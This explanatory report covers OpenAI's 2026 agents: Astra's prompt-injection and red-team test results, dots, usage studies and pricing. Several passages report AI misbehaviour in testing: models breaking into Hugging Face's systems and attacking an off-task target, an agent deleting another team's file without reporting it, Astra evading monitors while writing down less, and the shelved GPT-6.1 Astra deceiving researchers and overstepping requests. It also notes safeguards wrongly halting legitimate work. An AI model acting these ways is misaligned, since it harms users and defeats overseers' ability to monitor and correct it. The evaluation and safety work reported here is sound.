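In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that planted instructions in outside content, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. Failures fell from about 38 per 1,000 attacks to about two.

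Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, tried 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a given scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. This result is more worrying, and probably more relevant to an agent that reads a mailbox every day, because anyone who knows the address can keep trying.

OpenAI tested that situation with dots. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. Human testers posing as coworkers and online services did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and said this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. Some known vulnerabilities remain, but OpenAI judged them acceptable because the attacks usually took a lot of preparation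 and often worked only if the user had given the agent very broad permission.

Even without an attack, dots can go beyond the intended task during long use. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which the limits changed without the user saying so. It flagged 8.6% of the tests for going beyond the intended task when there were five tasks between the first and last, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of these violations was severe. They included editing a shared document and carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, which is close to what Ambrosino described. OpenAI noted that the same can happen in ordinary Codex sessions with several requests in a row.

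### Reasons to doubt the good results

Most of these tests come from OpenAI, which chose the scenarios and had a product to sell. But it built some of them after Astra's training had finished, so the model could not have trained on them. OpenAI also warned that a test with no failures does not prove that a model will respect every limit elsewhere.

An outside test supports that warning. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra overstepped its limits more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulated security work with some safeguards off. Those conditions are very different from office work, but the result means that Astra isn't more careful than Sol at every task.

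Astra is also harder to monitor. Whenever any customer uses Astra with tools, OpenAI now checks for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. These checks rely partly on the model's written reasoning. In tests that pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, called a model that misbehaves less but hides it better "exactly the scary combination". For most users, the reduction in misbehaviour probably matters more for now, since nobody is pushing their agent to evade a monitor. But OpenAI's confidence that misbehaviour has fallen depends partly on its ability to detect it.

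While OpenAI was testing its models on very difficult security problems, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, one of Work's first models, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The breach shows how far a persistent agent may go when the permitted route doesn't work. It is little evidence of how often Work would misbehave on ordinary office tasks, such as preparing a sales report, because these are very different from the security problems in the tests.

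OpenAI tightened its controls and built a test to see whether the behaviour would recur. The test used extremely hard security problems and included an easier target outside the assigned task. At maximum effort, Sol attacked that target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did, although Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases.

### What the cheating tests measure

Gray Swan has since tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gray Swan keeps the test material private so that developers can't train on it.

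The scenarios described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The same could easily happen to an office worker who asks an agent to clear out a shared drive.

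The result is limited good news for ChatGPT's users. In its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such a model will cause more trouble when more is at stake. That seems plausible, since an agent that deletes a colleague's file to finish a chore may ignore more important limits too. But a model that behaves well on small tasks might still behave badly under more pressure, as the security tests suggest.

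An agent with a low cheating rate may also still make many honest mistakes. The agent in the budget example that opened January's file instead of July's wasn't cheating, and neither was the one that wrote to the wrong Hendersons. The rate doesn't cover prompt injection either, which Gray Swan has a separate test for. Some cheating may also go unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

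### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond the original request without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

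The model was due in ChatGPT and Codex in October and would have handled more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The fault is closely related to that selling point. Users want an agent that can do a long job without constantly interrupting them, but a model that has learned this too well may not ask when it should. If it then misreports what it did, the user can't easily correct it.

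These faults would produce some bad answers in a chatbot, but in a product with access to people's accounts they would also weaken the safeguards, because the confirmation policy works only if the model follows it. Auto-review might catch some of the actions taken without confirmation, but OpenAI would be relying on it to make up for the failure of the confirmation policy.

OpenAI deserves credit for holding the model back only weeks before the planned release. The decision also shows that the improvement from Sol to Astra was not guaranteed to continue with the next model. A day later OpenAI launched dots, which need less supervision than any of its earlier agents, and ran them on the older GPT-6 Astra.

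### Too many approvals or too few

The obvious response to these problems is to make the agent ask more often. Mistral, a French AI company whose office agent is also called Work, does this. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the agent stops to ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. This rule is easy to understand, and with it the piano teacher would not have had to apologize.

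Approving each action could also become tiresome. Tidying a calendar with 30 entries might take 30 approvals, and by the twentieth most people would be clicking without reading. The approvals would then protect the company more than the user, because the user would technically have agreed to everything.

OpenAI's option to allow low-risk actions avoids much of this, but it leaves the software to determine which actions are low-risk. Extra caution elsewhere can also cause problems. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work as misuse or unauthorised behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this could slow, pause or stop tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. An agent left working overnight could stop hours before its user notices.

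For most people, it is probably sensible to let the agent read and draft freely but make it ask before sending, paying for or deleting anything. Reading can expose the agent to planted instructions, but asking for permission to open each email wouldn't help much, because the user can't tell which one contains them either. The user is more likely to notice a problem when the agent asks to send a file to someone they've never heard of, unless they have already approved so many routine requests that they've stopped checking.

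## Dots, the agents that act without being asked

In June, Sottiaux described a personal agent that would help people with everything in their lives. OpenAI launched dots, its attempt at such an agent, at DevDay on 29 September 2026. A dot is an always-on agent that works for one person. The user gives it goals and connects it to email, a calendar and other apps, and it looks for ways to help between conversations. ChatGPT Work acts only on a request or a Scheduled Task, but a dot can also find tasks itself.

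Dots are nearly as easy to reach as Sottiaux had wanted. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post, users can contact a dot through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack, Teams or voice calls. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots are still some way from doing "everything", and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists mostly office tasks, such as scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems.

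### One long conversation

Work users normally start a new conversation for each job, whereas a dot has one conversation that continues indefinitely. In *Vibe Check*, a review for the technology publication Every, Shipper (2026) described a dot called Boo that sat just below the "New chat" button. Shipper gave Boo instructions, and Boo started and managed other ChatGPT conversations. ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an AI-written summary of a newsletter, adds that a dot can start these conversations in Codex or Work and report back when they finish.

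While Shipper was rescheduling a flight, Boo warned that the new time would clash with a meeting request in Slack. Work could have found the clash if Shipper had asked it to check Slack first, but Shipper hadn't read the message and so had little reason to ask.

Each dot also has its own computer and browser in the cloud, so it can keep working when the user's laptop is closed. Work could already run on OpenAI's computers and use a browser there. A dot starts with the information about the user in ChatGPT's memory, then learns from feedback how the user likes things done.

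The background work is the bigger change. A Scheduled Task in Work can respond to a new email, but the user has to choose the event and write the instructions in advance. A dot can start from a broad goal, and the model works out which messages are relevant. This helps with problems nobody foresaw, but makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict.

Embiricos said the advance was mostly in presentation, since people could already do much of this in Codex. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), 赛博禅心's Chinese account of DevDay, supports this by reporting that the same harness runs Codex, Work and dots. Some customers had the same impression. In *ChatGPT Dots* (2026), Hoeijmakers describes reading OpenAI's email about dots several times and struggling to see what was new, having already connected AI to documents, correspondence and a calendar and used it to automate recurring tasks. After a few days with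 a dot, Hoeijmakers began to see a difference in that people give ordinary AI tools questions and instructions but give a dot responsibilities.

Presentation may matter a lot. ChatGPT Agent lost most of its users in 2025, partly because people didn't know what to use a general agent for. A dot suggests work, so users don't have to think of a task themselves, and a better model alone would not have solved that problem.

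### What a dot does alone, and when it asks

When the user is busy with something else, a dot reads the connected apps using read-only tools, which can search a mailbox but can't send anything from it. OpenAI calls this background reading "proactive research" (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*).

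This limit applies to the research, but a dot can do more than that. OpenAI wants it to deliver finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". Inside the company, dots start investigating a software bug as soon as someone reports it in Slack. When a dot finds something, it can tell the user, prepare the next step or, if it has permission, take that step.

Users partly decide which steps need approval. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, they choose what their dot may do on its own, review its work and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set their preferences in Custom Rules and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions.

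In examples from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, or watches several websites for apartments within the user's budget. These tasks only involve reading and comparing, and OpenAI doesn't mention approval for them. In another example, the price of a television drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy by itself, but starts a refund request only once the user approves. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet also need the user's approval.

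In these examples, the dot asks before dealing with another business or spending money in the user's name. That roughly matches ChatGPT's general approval rules.

Custom Rules could move that boundary. For example, a consultant might let a dot decline internal meetings that clash with the calendar but require approval for any message to a client. The model would still have to identify who is a client, and a new client might not be in the address book yet. Writing good rules probably takes some thought, and by early December Tom's Guide had published *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* to help.

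### The missing invoice

Reynar quotes OpenAI's account of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The tester's dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it.

To do this, a dot needs evidence that its user did the work, such as an editor's email accepting an article, and evidence that no invoice followed. The email is fairly easy to find, but confirming that no invoice exists is much harder because the dot can search only the apps it is connected to. If the user had sent the invoice from an accounting program the dot couldn't read, the dot might miss it and prepare a second one.

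The dot also has to get the details right. It might take the fee from an old email when the editor had agreed to a higher one over the phone.

Approval works well here because an invoice is short and the tester knows what he wrote, what he was owed and probably whether he had already asked for it. Rejecting a wrong suggestion would take him a minute. If the dot sent a duplicate without asking, the publication might pay twice, or its accounts department might question it.

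The case is also simple because only one person needs to act. Reynar, whose company has its own automation product, gives the example of a vendor who emails an employee a new renewal date for a contract. The employee's dot may find the date, but whoever will act on it also needs to know. A personal dot works for its owner, so it might not tell anyone else.

OpenAI's partial answer is specialist dots, which companies can set up for roles such as accounting, marketing or law. An accounting dot could watch for contract renewals no matter which employee gets the email, if the company has given it access to the right mailboxes. Setting up that access takes more planning than connecting one person's calendar.

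### What reviewers tried

Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer reported the most favourable early test. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Newton had tried several agents and, after limited testing, was most impressed with dots, which he called highly capable, intuitive and focused on actual work. His dot, a blue cloud named Kicker, declined a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions.

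Kicker's hardest job was helping to fill in a document for an insurance broker. It found the lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents. This help is valuable because such a chore can easily take an afternoon, but the completed document is much harder to approve than an invoice. To be sure the answers are right, someone has to open the lease and the budget, which is a good part of the work the dot was supposed to save.

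Shipper was more critical. During several days of testing, the dot became Shipper's main way of using ChatGPT, and it sorted incoming emails and Slack requests so that Shipper could deal with them without opening the inbox. But it often dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and failed to connect to the browser in the ChatGPT app. Both Shipper and the dot got confused about whether the dot should work on its own computer, in that browser or in a separate conversation it had started. Shipper advised most people to wait a week or two.

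OpenAI can fix some of these faults quickly. The confusion about where the work happens may last longer, because it comes from the design. OpenAI added dots to an app that already had Chat, Work and Codex, and a dot can pass jobs to the other agents, so a user looking for a half-finished document has one more place to check.

Shipper also found that a dot edited Google Docs very slowly through its browser, a delay that documents in Space did not have. This gives users a reason to move their files to OpenAI, even if their colleagues still use Google.

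Other reviewers also kept using their dots. In *OpenAI's Dots*, written the week of the launch, Voorhees reported turning to a dot named Puck more and more. In December, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* said the best part was what the dot did without being asked, and that it had already spotted something the writer had completely missed.

That is decent evidence that dots can find useful things to do. However, the reviewers were journalists and people who run small companies, who are unusually likely to benefit because they have crowded inboxes and are used to trying software. The early tests were also short, so they might have missed a problem that OpenAI found in its own tests, where dots were more likely to exceed the intended task as the number of related tasks grew. It would also help to know how many of a dot's suggestions people ignore, since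 frequent interruptions that are rarely useful can soon become annoying.

### From Pro to Plus

OpenAI first offered dots to subscribers on its Pro and Business Premium plans, with a beta for Enterprise customers. Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots needed a lot of computing power, and that starting small would help both OpenAI and its users learn how people used them. Dots need this power because they may keep working while their users are asleep, for example by reading email, when a chatbot would use almost none.

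Enterprise administrators could try dots in a preview that ran until 18 November. After that, OpenAI turned dots on by default unless an administrator opted out, as it had done with Work in the summer. Each employee can create one personal dot.

On 2 December, OpenAI added dots to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, at no extra cost and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Business Standard customers can use them too. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, told Ortiz that more efficient models had made the wider release possible. Users with personal plans must be at least 18.

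Plus subscribers in the US also got ChatGPT Wallet, and dots became able to sign in to websites with a password manager. Plus subscribers therefore got a more capable agent than the first Pro subscribers had received in September, and on a cheaper plan. Altman told reporters at the launch to expect a mass-market product for billions of people "someday", but dots still require a paid plan.

### Muse and Instinct

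Meta already has a free consumer agent, Muse. In the week before DevDay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, heavily promoted Muse as a future peer of Instagram and WhatsApp. The startup Instinct offers a personal agent that people can message.

Muse and dots both have cute characters that users can name, but the companies plan to earn money from them differently. Zuckerberg has said that Meta will fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Meta will therefore earn more when Muse's users buy things, which could make it harder to trust the agent's advice on whether to buy. OpenAI charges a subscription and for now takes no cut of purchases through Wallet, so it has less reason to push a sale. But it also has an advertising business and could change its terms as dots reach more people.

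Newton preferred dots for work. Shipper thought people who already relied on Muse or Instinct probably had little reason to switch unless they also used ChatGPT or Codex a lot. An agent becomes more useful as it learns its user's habits and connects to more accounts, and switching to another company's agent means losing some of that usefulness.

This favours whichever agent people set up first, and Muse has a large advantage there because it is free.

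## How many people use the agents, and for what

In late September 2026, OpenAI said that more than 35 million people a week were using ChatGPT Work or Codex. That was about seven times as many as had used Codex in early June, before Work existed, but about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI has published less about what people do with the agents. The most detailed evidence is a study of Codex users that dates from June.

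### The user counts

OpenAI changed what it counted as it added products, so these figures don't form a single series.

| Date in 2026 | Users | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | More than 1.6 million | Codex, weekly |
| 2 June | More than 5 million | Codex, weekly |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and Work combined, weekly |
| August | 20 million | The app that Codex and Work share, period not stated |
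| 29 September | More than 35 million | Codex and Work combined, weekly |

The March figure, from Fortune (2026), was more than triple the number before OpenAI released a new coding model in early February. The June figure is from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Both figures cover only Codex, most of whose users were programmers at the time.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), the July figure was OpenAI's own estimate of how many people used either of two agents in a week, and it did not count paying users separately. When Brockman said at the end of July that Codex had ten million users, he was probably using this combined figure.

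OpenAI had been announcing a new milestone almost every day that month. 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), published on 16 July, complained that the company had not explained what period "active" covered or what someone had to do to count as a user. Outsiders therefore couldn't distinguish programmers who had moved to the new app from ChatGPT users who were trying an agent for the first time. OpenAI was also encouraging people to use the agents more by resetting their usage allowances, first at six million users, when it also temporarily removed the five-hour limit on Plus, Business and Pro plans, and again at eight million.

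In August, TechCrunch reported that 20 million people used the shared app and that OpenAI had not said how many used Work and how many used Codex. The new desktop app also contains Chat, so the 20 million may include people who never gave an agent a task. If so, the number of agent users grew more slowly between July and August than the table suggests, and faster in September.

The September figure of 35 million again covers the two agents. 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported it from DevDay, along with 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and 2.5 million businesses using OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which might cover more than ChatGPT, though the difference is probably small. OpenAI launched dots the same day, so the 35 million can't include people who use only a dot.

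The growth is too large for changes in definition to explain. Even if half of the 35 million only opened Work out of curiosity, the rest would be more than three times the number who used Codex in June. Work and Codex have reached about five times the share of ChatGPT's weekly users that ChatGPT Agent had at its peak in 2025. It is too early to know whether they will keep that share, since a weekly total can grow even as many users leave and new ones replace them.

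### OpenAI's study of Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people use an agent. It analyses OpenAI's records of Codex and ChatGPT up to 11 June, and compares people with personal accounts (free or paid), people with Business or Enterprise accounts, and OpenAI's own workers.

Automated classifiers labelled samples of requests by kind of task and kind of user, and the researchers worked with the totals without reading anyone's messages. Someone whose requests over 30 days were mostly about software, for example, counted as a developer. The researchers checked these labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees, and the classifier put more than 90% of engineers and more than 90% of sales staff in the expected group. That is reassuring, but engineers and sales staff are easy to tell apart, and a data analyst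 who writes short programs would be harder to classify.

| | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who used a skill in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

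The first two rows cover everyone who used either ChatGPT or Codex. In organisations, the share using Codex was just above zero in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

The study was less independent than Axios made it sound by crediting it to OpenAI, Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania. David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Pennsylvania worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI, and the other four authors, including Aaron Chatterji of Duke, worked for the company. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every figure came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and had an interest in showing that people were moving to agents. Still, the study included some unflattering results, such as that more than 99% of OpenAI's personal users had not used its main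 agent in a month, which suggests that the company was not trying only to impress investors.

### How under 1% of users produce 16.5% of the tokens

An agent writes far more output tokens per request than a chatbot does, so a few agent users can account for a large share.

Suppose 1,000 people with personal accounts use ChatGPT in a month, and each gets 20 answers of 500 tokens, for a total of 10 million tokens. Eight of these people, or 0.8%, also use Codex. Each gives it ten tasks, and Codex writes 25,000 tokens per task, for a total of 2 million. Codex then accounts for 2 million of the 12 million tokens, or 16.7%.

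The numbers are invented, but the resulting share is close to the real one. Token share is a poor guide to people's habits. In this example, ChatGPT answered 20,000 questions and Codex did 80 tasks, so Codex handled 0.4% of the requests but wrote a sixth of the text.

The same effect appears inside organisations. The average engineer with an organisational account got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens engineers generated. The first figure gives each engineer equal weight, including the many who never opened Codex, while the heaviest users dominate the second. For legal staff the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Only a handful of lawyers had taken up agents in earnest, so the higher figure overstates how widely lawyers used them.

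Token counts also don't measure value. An agent that rewrites a document five times generates more tokens than one that gets it right the first time. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. That doesn't mean legal employees did 13 times as much legal work.

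### What people ask Codex to do

Codex users in all three groups mostly asked for work on software. They had Codex write new code, explain existing code, test changes, configure applications and maintain the systems that software runs on. Organisations concentrated most on writing and understanding code. OpenAI's workers used Codex more for research and for business functions such as recruiting and sales.

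Within organisations, executives and managers used Codex heavily for documents and similar material, as did sales, marketing and recruiting staff. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, the company's non-technical workers also regularly used it for technical tasks outside their job descriptions, such as automating a process or converting data between formats. They seem to have used the agent for work they would otherwise have asked a colleague who could program to do, or would never have attempted.

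Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among personal accounts and 189-fold in organisations. These multiples are large mainly because so few non-developers used it at the start. By June, OpenAI estimated that professionals outside software development made up about 20% of Codex's users, or roughly a million people a week. That is a respectable number for a tool whose early versions presented them with questions about code, but very small compared with ChatGPT's audience.

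This part of the study is also the most likely to be out of date. The data end four weeks before OpenAI launched Work, which it designed for people who don't program. The agents have gained about 30 million weekly users since June, and many of them are probably people who don't program. OpenAI has not published a comparable breakdown for Work, so it is unclear whether the typical agent user is still writing software.

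### Larger tasks

Johnston and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need to do each requested task without AI. The requests came from a random 0.1% of personal accounts, limited to people who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. In December 2025, 35.4% of Codex users in this sample made at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more. By May 2026, the share had risen to 70.2%. For tasks of eight hours or more, it rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

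A quarter of users handed over a full day's work, but part of the rise may come from people using Codex more often. If one request in a hundred were an eight-hour task, someone who made two requests a month would have a 2% chance of including one, and someone who made 30 would have a 26% chance, even though their requests were no more ambitious. More frequent use probably doesn't explain the whole rise. On the same assumptions, nearly everyone making 30 requests would have included a one-hour task, but almost a third of users did not, so people also seem to have started asking for more.

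The classifier assessed only the request, not the result, so an eight-hour task counted whether Codex finished it, abandoned it or got it wrong. GPT-5.5 rarely matched the professional's work on the long freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Software tasks are probably easier for an agent than that mix of projects, but many of the eight-hour requests must have needed a good deal of help.

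Users typically began a session by giving the agent a task, then sent smaller corrections and additions. The first message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work.

### Skills and several agents at once

The share of weekly Codex users who had used a skill, or set of reusable instructions, rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Some skills, such as image generation, came with Codex, and using one hardly amounts to reorganising one's work. But most of the growth came from plugins and from custom skills, which people or their employers had to write. They presumably wrote them for tasks they expected to repeat, such as a monthly report.

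Running several agents at once was much less common outside OpenAI. About two-thirds of external users never ran two at once during the week before 11 June, and most of the others never ran more than two. At OpenAI, 28.6% of workers had five or more running at some point. The researchers counted any overlap of more than 30 seconds, so some of the overlap may have come from workers starting one task just before another finished.

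At OpenAI, employees in the top 1% of usage had agents running for a combined 71 hours in an average day, equivalent to nearly three agents working around the clock. The median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours.

Johnston and colleagues present agent use at OpenAI as a preview of what it may look like elsewhere once obstacles such as cost, permissions, training and managers' doubts are gone. OpenAI has removed most of these obstacles for its own staff, who have no usage limits, know the models well and can learn from the people who build them. In January, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April, Codex accounted for about 20% of their tokens, and a month later for about 75%, during a company-wide campaign that included training sessions.

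That speed suggests that an employer can do a lot to spread agents among people who don't program, but it is weaker evidence that other employers will want to. OpenAI's managers had a product to promote as well as work to get done, and employees who ignored Codex would have been going against the company's strategy. A hospital or an accounting firm would also have to pay for the tokens and take responsibility for the agents' mistakes.

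### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Two studies of Perplexity, an AI search company that also sells agents, offer a useful comparison because its agents did not begin as coding tools. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) covers an agent that works in a web browser. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, early users gave it tasks including shopping, travel, learning, job hunting and office work, and the mix differed between personal, professional and educational use.

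Codex users therefore probably concentrated on software as much because of who Codex was for as because of what agents are good at. When an agent runs in a browser, people try it on the things they do in a browser. Work has both a browser and office tools, which makes it more likely that people will use it for a wider range of tasks than they used Codex for in June.

The second study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), by Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, compared similar tasks in Perplexity's ordinary search product and in Computer, its more autonomous agent. Computer did substantially more of the work, shortened completion times and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. Both studies are independent of OpenAI, but not of Perplexity, whose co-founders Denis Yarats and Johnny Ho co-wrote the first. The studies are good evidence that people who choose to use an agent find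 varied uses for it, but they provide little evidence of how many people will choose one.

It is less clear whether this activity produces more finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this among programmers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), they found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

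With increases of that size, a team that used to make 100 code changes for every ten releases would make 280 changes and 13 releases, or more than twice as many changes per release. Some of the extra changes may improve the product, but people still have to review them, decide which ones belong in the next version and fix whatever breaks, and their work hasn't sped up by the same amount. Johnston and colleagues cite the study as evidence that human work later in the process remains a bottleneck.

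Software should be one of the easier places to turn an agent's output into a finished product, because tests can catch many of the errors, while office work has fewer automatic checks. If ChatGPT Work lets an analyst write three market reports a week instead of one, the time a manager needs to read them and the wait for the monthly committee meeting that acts on them will limit the benefit. The finding is also a rough guide to how much to discount the token figures. If nearly three times the coding activity yields 30% more releases, 50 times the tokens could easily yield an improvement too small to notice.

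Evidence from office work is similar, though it concerns an assistant, not an agent. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which some workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. According to Johnston and colleagues, these workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but showed little sign of taking on more tasks or different ones.

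### Whether people have stopped chatting

Most ChatGPT users don't use the agents, at least according to the figures OpenAI has published. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users when OpenAI announced its funding round in March, 1 billion by July and 1.2 billion in late September. It gained about 200 million users between July and September, while the agents reached 35 million users in total. Work is part of ChatGPT, so the 1.2 billion includes some agent users, but subtracting all 35 million would still leave more than 1.1 billion people.

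These counts don't show how much each person uses ChatGPT. Someone who used to ask ten questions a day and now asks two a week is still a weekly user. Heavy users may be moving their serious work to agents while occasional users keep the total growing. Organisations already got most of their tokens from Codex in June, which fits that pattern, but more than four-fifths of their users had not used Codex in the previous month.

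Chat has come closest to disappearing at OpenAI itself, where Codex produced 99.8% of workers' tokens. The "senior OpenAI employee" who said chat was dead may have described the company's own workers fairly, but the claim did not fit its customers well.

Even at OpenAI, people who leave ChatGPT may not have stopped chatting. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of responses to Codex users as a whole involved an outside tool, such as a web search or a program. In the other 40% or so, the agent only wrote back. Some of those responses were probably plans or progress reports, and others ordinary answers to questions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected real sessions between open-source programmers and coding agents for *SWE-chat*, and found that users spent a substantial part of them correcting the agent.

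Usage therefore supports the more modest claim that chat is a poor way to hand over a large job. People who had an agent gave it longer tasks, wrote instructions they could reuse and, in a minority of cases, supervised several agents at once. But most of ChatGPT's users may not have many large jobs to hand over. Someone who wants to know whether a rash needs a doctor, or how to word a condolence card, has little to delegate and would be better served by a chatbot that answers at once than by an agent that takes 20 minutes.

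It will soon be harder to tell from OpenAI's figures how many people use agents. Once the company merges the Chat and Work tabs, users will no longer choose an agent by clicking on a tab, so the number of agent users will depend on which responses OpenAI decides to count. ChatGPT was already using a tool in 21.9% of its responses in June. Counting everyone who received such a response could raise the reported number of agent users from tens of millions to hundreds of millions, even if nobody changed how they use ChatGPT.

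## How agent use is priced

Most people use ChatGPT for free, but most Codex users were paying in June 2026, according to people familiar with the matter whom Criddle cited in the Financial Times. Criddle wrote that OpenAI's executives increasingly saw ChatGPT as a gateway to more valuable products. With the redesign, OpenAI offers an agent to people who came to chat, hoping that some of them will find it useful enough to pay for.

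The Codex figure supports this plan less than it seems to. Codex's users in June were mostly programmers, whose employers often pay for their tools, so many may have been willing to pay before they tried it. A better test began in July, when free users could try Work and Codex in the desktop app. OpenAI has not published how many of them later subscribed.

If 1% of a billion users began paying $20 a month, OpenAI would gain 10 million subscribers and $2.4 billion a year. Its annualised revenue was already about $50 billion in late November, according to The Wall Street Journal, so the new subscribers would add a little under 5%, before the cost of running agents for them.

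Businesses could add more revenue. Criddle reported that they supplied roughly 40% of OpenAI's revenue and that the company expected 50% by the end of the year. Dresser had given almost the same share in April, so the share had barely changed in two months. OpenAI does not appear to have updated the figure since, although the number of businesses using its products rose from 2 million in June to 2.5 million in September. To reach 50%, business revenue would have to grow by half if consumer revenue stayed flat, or by 80% if consumer revenue grew by 20%.

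### What each plan includes

The table shows the main plans in early December. The prices come from the software vendor Morph, and the Chat models come from OpenAI's October release notes.

| Plan | Monthly price | Chat | Work and Codex | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Luna model, unlimited text chats | Limited use in the desktop app | No |
| Go | $8 | Luna model, longer memory | Limited use in the desktop app | No |
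| Plus | $20 | Sol model | Shared allowance with five-hour and weekly limits | Yes |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Sol model and GPT-6 Pro | Larger shared allowance, no five-hour limit for now | Yes |
| Business | From $20 per user, billed annually | Sol model | Allowance for each user, then shared credits | Yes |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Depends on the employer's settings | Credits, dollars per token or fixed limits, depending on the contract | Yes, on by default |

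Dots' work did not count towards subscribers' allowances for the first month, and at the end of October OpenAI said it would continue to offer extended limits, according to McNeal (2026) in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. The company also plans to sell additional dots, but it had not announced a price when Forlini (2026) wrote *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*.

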